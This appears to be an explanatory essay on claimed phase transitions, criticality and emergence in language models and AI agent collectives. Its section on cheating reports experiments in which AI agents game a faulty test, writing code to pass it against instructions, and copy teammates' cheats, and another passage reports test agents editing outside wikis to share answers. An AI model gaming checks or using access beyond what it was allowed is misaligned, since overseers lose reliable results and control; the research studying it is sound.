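Several quantities follow power laws near a critical point, and fixed equations relate their exponents. In the two-dimensional Ising model, correlations at the critical point fall with distance with an exponent η of 1/4. As the temperature approaches the critical point, the distance over which spins influence each other grows with an exponent ν of 1, and fluctuations grow with an exponent γ of 7/4. These values satisfy the theoretical relation γ = ν(2 − η). Anyone can fit one exponent to almost any data, but three exponents measured separately are unlikely to satisfy such a relation by chance.

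Some transitions, such as the boiling of water at ordinary pressure, have no critical point. Their signs are a jump in the order parameter, two coexisting phases, and hysteresis, meaning that the system switches at different points depending on whether the control parameter is rising or falling.

### Steep curves without interactions

A curve can bend sharply even when the parts of a system do not interact. Suppose each of many independent units has an energy of either 0 or 1. As the temperature rises, the average energy follows an S-shaped curve that is steepest at a temperature of about 0.42. The curve has the same shape for ten units as for ten million, so it does not sharpen as units are added. Physicists call this kind of smooth change a crossover.

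Something similar happens in language models, which have their own temperature setting, T. To choose the next token, the model raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Setting T to 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, setting T to 0.5 changes them to 0.94 and 0.06, and setting it to 2 changes them to 0.67 and 0.33.

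In *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) measured how quickly the distribution of a model's outputs changes as the sampling temperature T rises. With one prompt, the 70-million-parameter Pythia model changed most quickly near T = 0.02 and T = 0.5. But a basic model that draws each word independently, according to its overall frequency, had a transition like the one at 0.5. Arnold and colleagues therefore think "crossover" may be the better word for the transition at 0.5. The outputs were only ten tokens long, so the experiment couldn't show what happens as texts get longer.

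They use "phase transition" for any sudden shift in behaviour, and their method detects some shifts that don't involve collective effects. When the prompt was a single whole number, the output of every Pythia model they tested changed sharply as that number went from 2020 to 2021, probably because Pythia's tokeniser encodes numbers just below 2021 as one token and numbers from 2021 upwards as two.

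### The case for a critical temperature in text

Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2024) make a much stronger case in *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*. They treat a text as the physical system, its length N as the system's size, and the sampling temperature as the control parameter. They first studied GPT-2 and Pythia, and a June 2026 revision focuses on the 160-million-parameter Pythia model.

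They labelled every word with one of 18 parts of speech and mainly tracked proper nouns. They measured correlation as the chance that two positions both hold a proper noun, minus the chance if the positions were independent. As the distance between the positions grew, the correlation levelled off above zero at T = 0.4 and fell as a power law with an exponent of about 0.2 at T = 1. At T = 1.6, it fell clearly faster, although the data couldn't establish that the decay was exponential. The Ising model goes through the same sequence as its temperature rises.

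They also varied the text length, N. For each length and temperature, they generated 10,000 texts, measured the share of proper nouns in each, and multiplied the variance of that share by N. If distant words are nearly independent, the variance shrinks as 1/N and the product stays constant. The product did level off above T = 1, but below T = 1 it kept growing in proportion to N.

The growth makes sense because models at low temperatures get stuck in loops. One text may repeat "The number of schools in the United States" indefinitely while another repeats a phrase with no proper nouns, so the difference between them never averages out. At high temperatures, the texts are gibberish.

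The results were similar for Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and for models of five other languages. They also held when the researchers ignored grammar and recorded only which characters were spaces. Untrained networks showed no such pattern. The dependence on length appeared around step 128 of the 143,000 training steps, and a growing variety of loops appeared around step 1,000.

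This is good evidence that a looping phase and an incoherent phase exist, because the researchers varied the size of the system and found different behaviour on either side of the proposed critical point. The evidence for the critical point itself is less complete, because the researchers estimate only one exponent. If correlations fall with an exponent of 0.2 at T = 1, their product should grow as N^0.8, or about 6.3-fold for texts ten times as long. Measuring that growth separately would test a relation between exponents, as would checking whether the curves for different text lengths collapse onto a single curve when rescaled.

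Nakaishi and colleagues go further and conclude that natural language is critical. Part of their argument is that the fully trained model fits real text best at T = 1, close to the transition. But training adjusts a model to fit real text at T = 1, so we would expect the best fit there with or without a critical point. Training doesn't obviously require the boundary between loops and gibberish to lie so close to T = 1, so that finding is more interesting.

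Other researchers put the transition at different temperatures. Sebastián Bahamondes reported one in GPT-2 at about T = 0.1, but Nakaishi's team thinks it is a different phenomenon. *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5 models of different sizes have the same critical temperature. That is a useful check on robustness, but it isn't finite-size scaling if the physical system is a text. Finite-size scaling would then require comparing texts of different lengths from the same model, because a model with more parameters produces a different kind of text.

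### A grammar with power laws at every temperature

The power law at T = 1 would be strong evidence of a critical point if power laws disappeared at other temperatures. In *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, Kühn and Rosenow (2026) built an artificial language in which power laws persist at other temperatures.

The language has 16 symbols. A text starts as one random symbol, which produces two symbols, each of which produces two more, and so on for ten generations. The last generation is the text, so every text has 1,024 tokens. We can think of the first symbol as the topic of the text and the later ones as its subtopics. There are 256 possible pairs, and each symbol can produce 16 of them. No two symbols share a pair, so we can work out the whole tree from the finished text. The pairs' probabilities are drawn at random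 once, and some pairs are far more likely than others.

Because the tree is fixed, Kühn and Rosenow can calculate the exact probability of the next token given all the earlier ones. They apply temperature to these probabilities as a language model does. The result is what a model would produce if it had learned the language perfectly, so training errors and network design can't affect it.

They generated 20 million texts at each temperature and measured the mutual information between the last token and the token r places before it, which is the number of bits of information that one provides about the other. The mutual information fell approximately as a power law in r at every temperature tested. Raising the temperature smoothly weakened the correlations and increased the exponent. They found no plateau at low temperatures and no switch to exponential decay at high ones. A power law fitted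 better than an exponential at every temperature, by the widest margin at T = 1 and above, where a disordered phase should favour the exponential.

The same held for other versions of the grammar. In one version, each symbol could produce only four combinations. The exponent then stopped rising at high temperatures, because a token with zero probability stays at zero at any temperature. When the researchers allowed other combinations 10% of the time, high temperatures weakened the correlations much as they had in the main experiment.

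The shape of the tree explains the power law. A simplified version with two symbols, +1 and −1, in which each symbol tends to match its parent, is an Ising model on a tree. If the correlation between parent and child is q, the correlation between two tokens decays exponentially with tree distance, as q^Δ, where Δ is the number of steps between them through the tree.

But tree distance grows very slowly with distance in the text. Neighbours with the same parent are two steps apart, and each doubling of the distance r from the last token adds only two more steps. Δ therefore grows as 2·log₂ r, and

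q^(2·log₂ r) = r^(2·log₂ q),

which is a power law in r. The mutual information is roughly proportional to the square of the correlation, so its exponent is −4·log₂ q.

If q is 0.9, two tokens with the same parent have a correlation of 0.81, and two tokens 512 places apart have a correlation of about 0.12. If the correlation fell by the same 19% with every token instead of every doubling of the distance, it would be about 10⁻⁴⁷ at 512 places. Changing the temperature of this Ising model changes q, and therefore the exponent, but the decay is a power law for any q between 0 and 1. The correlation also never plateaus, because q is below 1 at every temperature above zero.

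The simplified version is only a guide to the full language, because its temperature applies to the whole tree at once, while sampling temperature applies to one token at a time. The measurements are also limited because at high temperatures the correlations soon fall below the noise, sometimes leaving only three points for the fit.

### What the grammar implies for trained models

The grammar shows that power-law correlations don't require a critical temperature, so the power law at T = 1 is weak evidence for one on its own. The grammar doesn't refute the rest of Nakaishi's evidence. The trained models have a plateau at low temperatures that the grammar lacks, so something missing from the grammar must produce the plateau.

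Copying is a plausible cause of the plateau. A language model can repeat a phrase at any point, whereas in the grammar a token's place in the tree limits what can come next. Pythia's training uses about two million tokens per step, so the varied loops appeared after roughly two billion tokens. Olsson's team saw induction heads, which copy earlier text, appear in other models after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Researchers could test the connection by removing these heads, or by training models that copy less, and checking whether the plateau shrinks.

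The power laws in real language may also come from something other than tree structure. According to Mikhaylovskiy's *Writing as a Self-Organized Critical Process* (2026), a 2026 study by Nakaishi's group refuted the tree explanation for short-distance correlations. The grammar is therefore best used as a baseline. To show that a trained model is critical, researchers need to find behavior that the grammar doesn't produce.

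### Claims of self-organised criticality

A self-organised critical system reaches its critical point and stays there by itself, like the forest in the earlier example. A convincing case therefore has to show how the system corrects itself. Mikhaylovskiy asks for statistics that scale with the system's size, cascades of many sizes, and evidence that the system's own dynamics push it back when it moves away from the critical point.

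*PLDR-LLMs Reason at Self-Organized Criticality* (Gokden, February 2026) claimed that a family of language models reasons because training brings the models to a critical state. Ordinary attention compares two tokens by multiplying one token's list of numbers, called the query, by the other token's list, called the key. These models insert a matrix G between the two lists, and a small network calculates G from the text.

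Gokden varied two control parameters, the highest learning rate and the number of steps taken to reach it, across ten models with 110 million parameters each. The order parameter was the change in G between two runs of text generation, relative to G's average value. It was about 0.02 or less in the five models Gokden presents as successful near-critical ones, and 16 and 47 in the two main "sub-critical" ones. The near-critical models wrote readable text and averaged 41% to 43% on six multiple-choice tests, while the sub-critical ones wrote gibberish and averaged 35.5%, compared with about 34.7% for guessing.

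In August, Gokden (2026), in *Power Law Graph Attention*, treated self-organised criticality as a hypothesis and listed three weaknesses in the evidence:

- The labels "near-critical" and "sub-critical" depend largely on the order parameter and the quality of the text, which are the things they should explain.
- The experimenter chose the learning rates and warm-up periods, so the models didn't organise themselves.
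- There was only one training run for each combination of settings, so nobody knows how much the results vary.

Gokden adds that nobody has identified a feedback mechanism or measured finite-size scaling, susceptibility or the statistics of avalanches in these models.

The February results have further problems. An ordinary transformer is the special case in which G is always the identity matrix, so its order parameter is exactly zero even before training, when it can't reason at all. GPT-Neo-125M, an ordinary transformer of similar size, averaged 41.9%, slightly more than any of the four near-critical models trained on 8 billion tokens. Another model in the experiment scored 39.2%, well above the sub-critical models, even though its order parameter of 184 was much worse than theirs.

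The two groups may have a simpler explanation. During training, these models calculate G from a whole block of text, including the tokens they must predict. If a model's G varies with the text, it could leak information about those tokens. The model would then have a low training loss but fail when generating new text, as the sub-critical models did. This can't happen in a model whose G hardly varies. To test this explanation, researchers could calculate G only from earlier tokens and see whether the two groups still appear.

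Mikhaylovskiy used keystroke records from 4,992 essays to try to measure self-correction directly, though in people rather than models. In the finished essays, the typical range of correlations was about 37 words in the group of shortest essays and 71 in the group of longest. Rescaling the distances reduced the mismatch between the curves by about 55%. The study also reports that revisions tend to bring a text back towards the common pattern. Similar measurements during training would test the claim about language models much better.

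### A small transformer learns to spell

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) reports a transition during training. Hong and Hong trained a character-level transformer with 3.6 million parameters on Shakespeare, using five random seeds. Between epochs 230 and 250, several measures changed together. The average length of correctly spelled words began a rise from about 1.5 to 2.5 letters, and the number of different misspellings peaked before falling sharply.

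Hong and Hong's main order parameter was the variance in the number of correct words per 21-word stretch, divided by the mean. This ratio is near 1 for rare, random events and lower for evenly spaced ones. It fell from about 1 for correct words and rose towards 1 for incorrect words. Hong and Hong interpret these opposite changes as a reorganisation of how the network forms words.

Rising accuracy alone would produce the same flip. Suppose each word is correct with probability p, independently of the others. The number of correct words in a 21-word stretch then has a mean of 21p and a variance of 21p(1 − p), so the ratio of variance to mean is 1 − p. For incorrect words, the ratio is p. As p rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the ratio for correct words falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and the ratio for incorrect words rises from 0.1 to 0.9, even though the words are no more evenly spaced than before.

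A second measure, the distance between the observed counts and a Poisson distribution, would also change with accuracy. So although the measures are continuous, they aren't independent signs of a transition. The peak in misspellings needs another explanation, which could simply be that longer strings can go wrong in more ways. The study used one size of network and left finite-size scaling and critical exponents to future work.

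### Random languages with and without a transition

The best-supported transitions so far occur in simple models that researchers can simulate at many sizes or solve mathematically. In 2019, Eric DeGiuli proposed the random language model, which generates sentences from a grammar whose rules are drawn at random. He argued that such languages have a phase transition. In 2022, Nakaishi and Hukushima disputed this, reporting that with a finite vocabulary, making the rules more or less uneven produces no sharp transition.

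DeGiuli's grammars are context-free, meaning the rule for replacing a symbol does not depend on the symbols around it. Toji, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Phase transition on a context-sensitive random language model with short range interactions*, added a rule that depends on a symbol's two neighbours. In their main simulation, a sentence grows when a symbol splits into two copies of itself. Much more often, the program tries replacing a symbol with a different one. It keeps the change if the new symbol matches the neighbours at least as well as the old one, and otherwise keeps it with a probability that rises with temperature.

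This temperature is a parameter of the grammar, not a language model's sampling setting. The order parameter, like the one in the Ising model, measures whether one symbol dominates the sentence. With 20 distinct symbols, the order parameter changed more sharply near a temperature of 0.24 and fluctuated more as sentences lengthened from 16 to 4,096 symbols. After rescaling, the fluctuation curves for different sentence lengths fell on a single curve.

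The result is surprising because a one-dimensional chain at equilibrium with only short-range interactions normally has no such transition. A boundary between two blocks of different symbols adds a fixed amount of energy but can form anywhere, so a long enough chain always contains some boundaries. Toji and colleagues suggest that growth makes the transition possible. Two symbols far apart in the finished sentence may descend from symbols that were once neighbours, so early interactions can have effects over long distances.

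Correlations fell as a power law at every temperature below 0.24, as they do in a Berezinskii–Kosterlitz–Thouless transition. So even where a real transition exists, a power law needn't single out one temperature. The evidence for this type of transition is less secure than the evidence for a transition, because the rescaling assumed that the range of correlations grows as a power law near the transition, while in the standard form of this type it grows faster than any power law. The results are also numerical rather than proved.

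Hong and Hong describe work by Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, who showed mathematically that grokking in a two-layer network can be a discontinuous transition between memorising and generalising. Their simulations showed hysteresis and mixed phases, which are the signs physicists would look for in such a transition.

### Measurements that a sound claim would report

- What the researchers varied, what distinguishes the phases, and what counts as the system's size.
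- The order parameter and its fluctuations at several sizes, with repeated runs and error bars.
- How correlations change with distance below, at and above the proposed transition, compared with other possible curves.
- For a critical point, curves from different sizes that coincide after rescaling, and separately measured exponents that obey the known relations. For a discontinuous transition, hysteresis and coexisting phases.
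- The same measurements on a baseline without the proposed cause, such as words drawn by frequency or text from the tree grammar.
- For self-organised criticality, whether the system returns to the critical state by itself after someone pushes it away.

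## Separating causes from regularities in groups of AI agents

When large numbers of AI agents interact, their activity often follows heavy-tailed distributions. Such distributions can arise even if no agent reacts to any other, so they are not enough to show that the agents' influence on one another is the cause. The best-studied case is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. It works like Reddit, with agents writing posts in topic communities, commenting on posts or other comments, and voting posts up or down.

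### A power law that didn't last

For *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) collected about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by 184,909 active agents, from the platform's opening to 6 October. In the launch phase, the tail of the distribution of comments per post was consistent with a pure power law with an exponent of about 2.0. Over the whole period, a lognormal or a power law with a cut-off fit better.

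Someone who tested the launch data in February could reasonably have reported a power law, but would have been wrong to expect it to continue. The platform may have changed, since the number of weekly active agents fell more than tenfold after the launch. Or the cut-off may have been there from the start, but the launch data were too few to reveal it.

De Marzo and colleagues warn that misinformation could spread on Moltbook however weakly it passes between agents, because the engagement network is scale-free. That result requires the number of contacts per agent to have infinite variance, which a cut-off in the distribution rules out. It doesn't apply to the number of comments per post.

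The tail also depends on which data the analysts leave out. They excluded posts flooded by spam bots, which were 0.8% of posts but held about half of all stored comments. They also excluded the five default communities, which every new agent joins, from the distribution of posts per community. Both choices are sensible, but the excluded data show that bots and platform design can concentrate activity heavily. Holtz (2026) found in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* that one default community received 67.8% of all posts in the platform's first 3.5 days.

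### Testing for a critical branching process

Suppose each comment attracts a random number of replies, independently of the others. If the average is below one, discussions soon die out, and if it is above one, some grow forever. This branching process is critical when the average is exactly one. The depth of a large discussion (its longest chain of replies) and its width (the most comments at any one level) then both grow as n^0.5, where n is the number of comments, so depth times width grows in proportion to n.

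De Marzo and colleagues measured the depth and width of Moltbook discussions separately and found that depth grew as about n^0.1 and width as about n^1.1, where n is the number of comments. If a discussion grows from 25 comments to 100, a critical process should double both, but these exponents imply that depth grows by only 15% while width grows about 4.6-fold. Depth times width still grows roughly in proportion to n, as it does on Reddit and Twitter, so that product alone can't show that the discussions are critical.

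The product of depth and width was weak evidence to begin with. If a discussion has n comments on d levels, and its widest level has w comments, then d·w must be at least n. Since w can't exceed n, d·w is also at most d·n. The median discussion in this analysis had three levels, so its product had to lie between n and 3n whatever process produced the discussion.

The analysis covers only discussions with fewer than 100 comments, because the records of larger ones may be incomplete. Those larger discussions are 0.49% of posts but contain about 62% of comments, and they might behave differently. For the smaller discussions, an exponent of 0.1 is too far from 0.5 to support the critical interpretation. Agents mostly reply to the original post, so discussions get wider without getting much deeper.

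### Upvotes that lag behind comments

Average upvotes on Moltbook grow as the number of comments to the power 0.79, so a post with ten times as many comments has about 6.2 times as many upvotes on average. On Reddit the exponent is about 1. The explanation for the difference has to involve something that changes with the size of the discussion. If agents were equally less willing than people to upvote posts of every size, upvotes would fall by the same factor everywhere and the exponent would still be about 1.

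De Marzo and colleagues tested four candidates and rejected them all:

- **Downvotes.** Large discussions might attract more disapproval. But downvotes were only 0.31% of votes, and including them left the exponent at 0.79.
- **The author's standing.** Agents might vote for well-known authors regardless of the discussion. But when the researchers grouped posts by the author's reputation score, followers and similar measures, the exponent stayed below 1 in every group.
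- **Timing.** Upvotes might stop arriving before comments do. But when they compared posts at the same age, from two hours to three days, the exponent was always about 0.67.
- **Arguments.** Disagreement might attract replies without approval. But the exponent was slightly lower in discussions with more agreement than disagreement, the opposite of what this explanation predicts.

The paper describes the mechanism as an open question but calls the pattern a genuine behavioural regularity of AI collectives. That claim is stronger than the four tests support, because none of them examined the instructions the agents were following.

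### Causes that the data can't separate

Most Moltbook agents run on a program called OpenClaw, which regularly downloads a checklist from Moltbook and carries it out. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) studies the checklist's effects by using archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files to date six changes. New limits on posting changed behaviour immediately. Agents ignored general advice such as "upvote good posts" until it became an explicit step in the checklist. A redesign of the checklist in March halved daily posts.

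This is some of the best causal evidence from Moltbook, because the agents' behaviour changed when their instructions did. But every agent received the new instructions at about the same time, so there was no comparison group. The result also means that thousands of agents may act alike because they follow the same file, even if none of them influences another.

Feed ranking is another possible cause. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) found that 85.9% of first contacts between agents came through new posts with fewer than ten upvotes. If agents comment on whatever the feed shows them, the ranking could determine which posts get attention. The models also learned from human text, in which popular people attract more attention, so they may reproduce this pattern without learning it from one another. In *Let There Be Claws*, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) list both possibilities,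 along with chatbots' tendency to be agreeable, and say that a single observational study can't separate them.

Human operators make causes harder to identify. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered accounts, an average of about 88 each. If one person gives 88 agents the same instructions, their posts aren't 88 independent observations. Price and colleagues found one post with 886,840 upvotes, several times the number of agents that had ever posted or commented by October. Most of those votes must have come from accounts that had never posted or commented, or from accounts that voted repeatedly.

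Li tried to identify human involvement from the timing of posts, since an agent on a schedule should post at regular intervals. By this measure, 15.3% of agents with at least five posts looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and the rest were unclear. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in the main sample, almost all on one day. The timing measure is less certain than the finding about those four accounts. Li mainly checked it using a 44-hour shutdown, after which every agent had to log in again. Li concludes that human-run agents came back first, but elsewhere attributes a rise in regular posting after the restart to scheduled agents resuming before human operators did.

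De Marzo and colleagues reply that there is far too much activity for people to direct each interaction. That is probably right, but one person with a script can produce a large share of the activity.

### How other studies interpret the same tails

Ting, Minetaki and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, make one of the strongest causal claims. They report, based on 3,050 posts, that follower counts follow a power-law pattern and that an agent's follower count correlates with its reputation score (r = 0.43). They conclude that agents prefer to follow peers with a proven record. But the correlation accounts for less than a fifth of the variation. Followers could instead raise an agent's score by bringing it votes, and older accounts would have had more time to collect both followers and votes.

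Price and colleagues found a much larger gap and interpreted it more cautiously. The earliest quarter of agents to post averaged 1,692 upvotes each, compared with 1.9 for the latest quarter. Preferential attachment would produce this gap, but the early agents also had more time and less competition, and may have had more skilled operators or help from the platform. The researchers therefore describe the pattern as consistent with preferential attachment, but not as evidence for it.

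Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, compared the network of replies with random networks in which every agent kept the same number of connections. The real network was more clustered, so the number of connections alone can't explain its structure. They infer that agents form networks through different mechanisms than people do, although they accept that human-written prompts or platform design may be responsible. The comparison can't explain the heavy tail in the number of connections, because the random networks have the same tail.

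Some researchers doubt that the tail is a power law. *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks* (2026) reports an exponent of about 1.5 but describes the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, about 0.19, as too large for the network to be strictly scale-free.

*The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) adds that Moltbook has different kinds of post, including many formulaic commands for creating cryptocurrency tokens. The heavy tails may partly come from mixing these kinds.

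Holtz points out that heavy tails and short paths between members are common in human networks but not specific to them. Finding them on Moltbook is therefore weak evidence that agents socialise as people do. On more detailed measures, the agents looked much less human. In the first days, 93.5% of comments received no reply and 34.1% of messages were exact duplicates. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) similarly reports that agents ignored feedback and that no lasting influencers appeared. This is hard to reconcile with De Marzo and colleagues' view that Moltbook's regularities come from agents following majorities and preferring popular content.

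### A wiki that recorded what agents could see

Observational data are more informative when they include what each agent could see before it acted. In May and June 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing discovered they could edit several small German wikis, and used them to share answers. The wikis had no index, so agents found pages mainly through a list of recent edits. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) reconstructs that list for each decision about where to write.

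This let them separate the effect of a page's current visibility from that of its past popularity. Among pages with similar numbers of previous authors, a page with ten lines in the list was about eight times as likely to be chosen as a page with one. Among equally visible pages, having a few previous authors roughly doubled a page's chance of being chosen, but having more made no further difference.

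They then simulated agents that created a new page 26% of the time and otherwise picked a random line from a list of the last 100 edits. The simulation closely reproduced the heavy tail in the number of authors per page, with 8.4% of simulated pages having at least ten authors, compared with 9.7% of real ones. Each edit puts a page back at the top of the list, so pages that agents have just chosen are more likely to be chosen again. This can produce the heavy tail even if agents don't prefer popular pages. The Moltbook study nevertheless cites this work to support its claim that agents prefer popular content.

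The pattern in the wiki data could still have another cause. OpenAI gave many agents the same task at about the same time, and those agents needed the same page. The shared task, rather than agents copying one another, could therefore explain why a page with many recent edits also attracted the next agent. To rule this out, researchers would have to control what the agents see.

### Experiments on cheating

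Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, separated causes from regularities in 17 preregistered experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. About 80% of the agents were copies of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. Agents could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or they could cheat by writing code just to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

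In most of the experiments, Vaid decided what each agent saw in a shared record of its teammates' work. Each condition used new copies of the same model on the same problems, typically 14 with six attempts at each. The groups therefore differed only in what Vaid changed and in the randomness of the model's output, much as random assignment makes the groups in a drug trial comparable.

One early result shows why this control matters. Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone, but 33% of agents in teams cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid traced this apparent group effect to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When agents working alone received that sentence, 44% cheated.

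| Change | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|
| Add one accepted cheat to the record (gpt-5.6-luna) | 44% | 96% |
| The same (gpt-4.1) | 9% | 86% |
| The same (gpt-5.6-terra) | 17% | 58% |
| Add a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| Add an honest agent's warning, with the cheat unlabelled | 64% | 21% |

In Vaid's most quoted comparison, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, against 4% of those who saw only honest work. The results in the table are better evidence of cause, because the teammates in this comparison were working on the same problem. A problem that was easy to cheat on would produce both more cheats in the record and more cheating afterwards.

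Suppose nearly every agent cheats in some teams and hardly any do in others. Agents copying each other would produce that pattern, but so would giving some teams problems that tempt each agent independently. The number of cheaters per team could be identical in both cases, so a distribution fitted to those counts couldn't distinguish them. Adding an example of cheating to the record that agents see would increase cheating only if they were copying.

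Not every model showed the effect. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the experiments, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the unlabelled code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. On one problem, the share of the other agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

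The comparison between 44% and 2% is a correlation, because most of the cheating neighbours were not planted. In a separate experiment, only 2 of 159 agents in teams of 256 cheated when their record was empty, which supports a causal interpretation. But when agents saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% cheated, so some of the cheating in the networks may have been a response to failure rather than copying. The effect of warnings is clearer, since Vaid chose which networks received them. Warnings kept the cheating rate to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them.

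On another problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, despite the planted cheater. Whether cheating spreads therefore depends on the task as well as the connections between agents. Cheating reached 34% of agents in networks with random links and 26% in networks where neighbours shared neighbours, but the experiment had little power to detect a difference of this size.

### Permission or method

The experiments establish that seeing a cheat can cause an agent to cheat, but they don't identify the mechanism inside the agent. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat might act as permission, or that it might supply working code the agent wouldn't otherwise have thought of.

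The sentence about acceptance increased cheating without showing any code, which suggests that permission matters. But most agents also copied a cheat that the record labelled as rejected, and 34% cheated in an experiment where an AI reviewer had rejected all but one of the 172 cheats. These results suggest that the method matters too.

Vaid trained a probe on the internals of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, to distinguish working alone (0) from being told that cheating is allowed (1). Agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49, and those that saw the same cheat without labels scored 0.35. The permission explanation predicts a difference in this direction, but the 95% intervals overlap (0.36 to 0.61 and 0.22 to 0.47).

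For a stronger test, researchers could erase the direction that the probe detects and check whether agents copy less. They could also show agents an accepted cheat whose method is useless for the agents' own problem. If these agents still cheat more than agents shown the same code labelled as rejected, permission must be part of the cause.

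## Deciding whether a change deserves to be called emergence

Physicists and philosophers used the word "emergence" long before machine-learning researchers applied it to sudden gains in test scores. In the older sense, a system has emergent properties if a few summary variables are enough to describe and predict its behaviour without tracking its parts. A sudden jump is neither necessary for this kind of emergence nor enough to establish it.

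### More is different

The physicist Philip Anderson gave emergence its slogan in a 1972 article in *Science*, "More Is Different". He accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that anyone could reconstruct the rest of science from them. Large collections of particles need their own concepts. A magnet points in a particular direction, for example, although the laws governing its atoms favour no direction.

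Philosophers distinguish strong from weak emergence. David Chalmers calls a property strongly emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in principle, from complete knowledge of the parts, and he thinks consciousness is the only clear case. A weakly emergent property is merely unexpected given the parts. Mark Bedau is more precise, calling a large-scale state weakly emergent if it follows from the parts but nobody can derive it without simulating them step by step.

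The outputs of a neural network are at most weakly emergent, because anyone with the parameters can calculate them exactly. It remains open whether a shorter method can also predict them. Complex-systems researchers usually require such a method before they call something emergent, so their definition can conflict with Bedau's. A system that can be predicted only by simulation is weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, but it has no simpler theory and so would not usually count as emergent in theirs.

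Fluid dynamics is the standard example of a simpler theory. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, each with its own position and velocity. Engineers ignore these details and work with the density, pressure, temperature and flow at each place. This coarse-graining works because the details average out. In a region that holds n molecules on average, the density fluctuates by about 1/√n, which is 10% for 100 molecules and 0.1% for a million. The fluid description therefore improves steadily as the region grows, and there is no number of molecules at which air abruptly becomes a fluid.

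### The case against the machine-learning usage

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, argue that most claims about emergence in language models have little to do with this idea. In their view, familiar words such as "learning" and "compression" describe the results well enough. They would reserve "emergence" for cases where a model performs a task successfully and has formed new coarse-grained representations that explain how. They list five conditions and say the term typically applies when at least some of them hold:

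1. **Scaling.** Adding more parts of the same general kind produces a new organisation that allows a simpler description.
2. **Criticality.** The system changes rapidly, as in a phase transition, and its new organisation allows a new description.
3. **Compression.** The system uses compressed internal representations to become more accurate or efficient.
4. **Novel bases.** The system develops a small internal "alphabet" from which it can build up a much wider range of things.
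5. **Generalisation.** Abilities that the system acquired on one task help it with others.

Krakauer and colleagues also separate two sources of emergence. In "knowledge-out" systems, such as those studied in physics and chemistry, complicated behaviour comes from simple parts that follow simple rules. Quartz, for example, produces a voltage under pressure, though nobody designed its atoms to do that. "Knowledge-in" systems, such as brains, economies and language models, absorb a lot of structure from a complicated environment. Training adjusts every parameter of a language model individually, so an impressive ability may only reflect what was in the training text. Emergence is still possible in a knowledge-in system, but Krakauer and colleagues think anyone claiming it has to identify both the large-scale property and the small-scale mechanism that produces it.

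A test score can't show whether a network has learned a compact procedure. For example, there are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers. One network could store the sum of every pair, while another could add digit by digit, which takes only 200 rules (ten digits by ten digits, with or without a carry). Both would get full marks, but only the second would have a compact procedure.

Krakauer and colleagues also object to treating "scale" as a control parameter. Temperature is a single number, whereas scale stands for a huge body of text, a huge set of interdependent parameters, or both. Two training sets of a trillion tokens have the same scale even if only one contains worked arithmetic problems.

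This is a good objection to comparing different developers' models, but a weaker one when researchers train a family of models on the same data. Temperature also summarises the motion of many molecules, and it is useful because the other details of their motion hardly matter. Experiments can show whether the same is true of scale. It is largely true for loss within one family of models, but much less clear for individual tasks, since Lourie, Hu and Cho found smooth, predictable trends on fewer than half of the tasks they examined.

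Krakauer and colleagues accept some evidence of emergence, citing unpublished work by Florentin Guth and Brice Ménard on image networks whose test loss falls, rises, then falls again as the networks get larger. The curve alone proves little, because simple linear regression can also produce it. But Guth and Ménard found that the statistics of the networks' weights changed from exponential to scale-free at the peak. Krakauer and colleagues call this an emergent capability, which seems generous, because nobody has yet shown that the change in test loss and the change in weight statistics depend on each other.

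### Three-digit addition under the five conditions

GPT-3's developers found only 17 of 2,000 three-digit addition test problems in a search of the training data. They also reported that the largest model's accuracy fell to about 25% on four-digit sums and 9% on five-digit ones.

| Condition | Evidence so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Accuracy rose from 8% to 80% between 13 and 175 billion parameters | Signs that the larger model is organised differently inside |
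| Criticality | The rise looks steep | Models of intermediate size, and a measure of the supposed phases other than the score |
| Compression | The model can't have copied most of the answers | A compact procedure that the model demonstrably uses |
| Novel bases | None from the scores | Internal variables, such as a carried digit |
| Generalisation | The model solves sums that the search didn't find in its training data | Similar accuracy on longer numbers |

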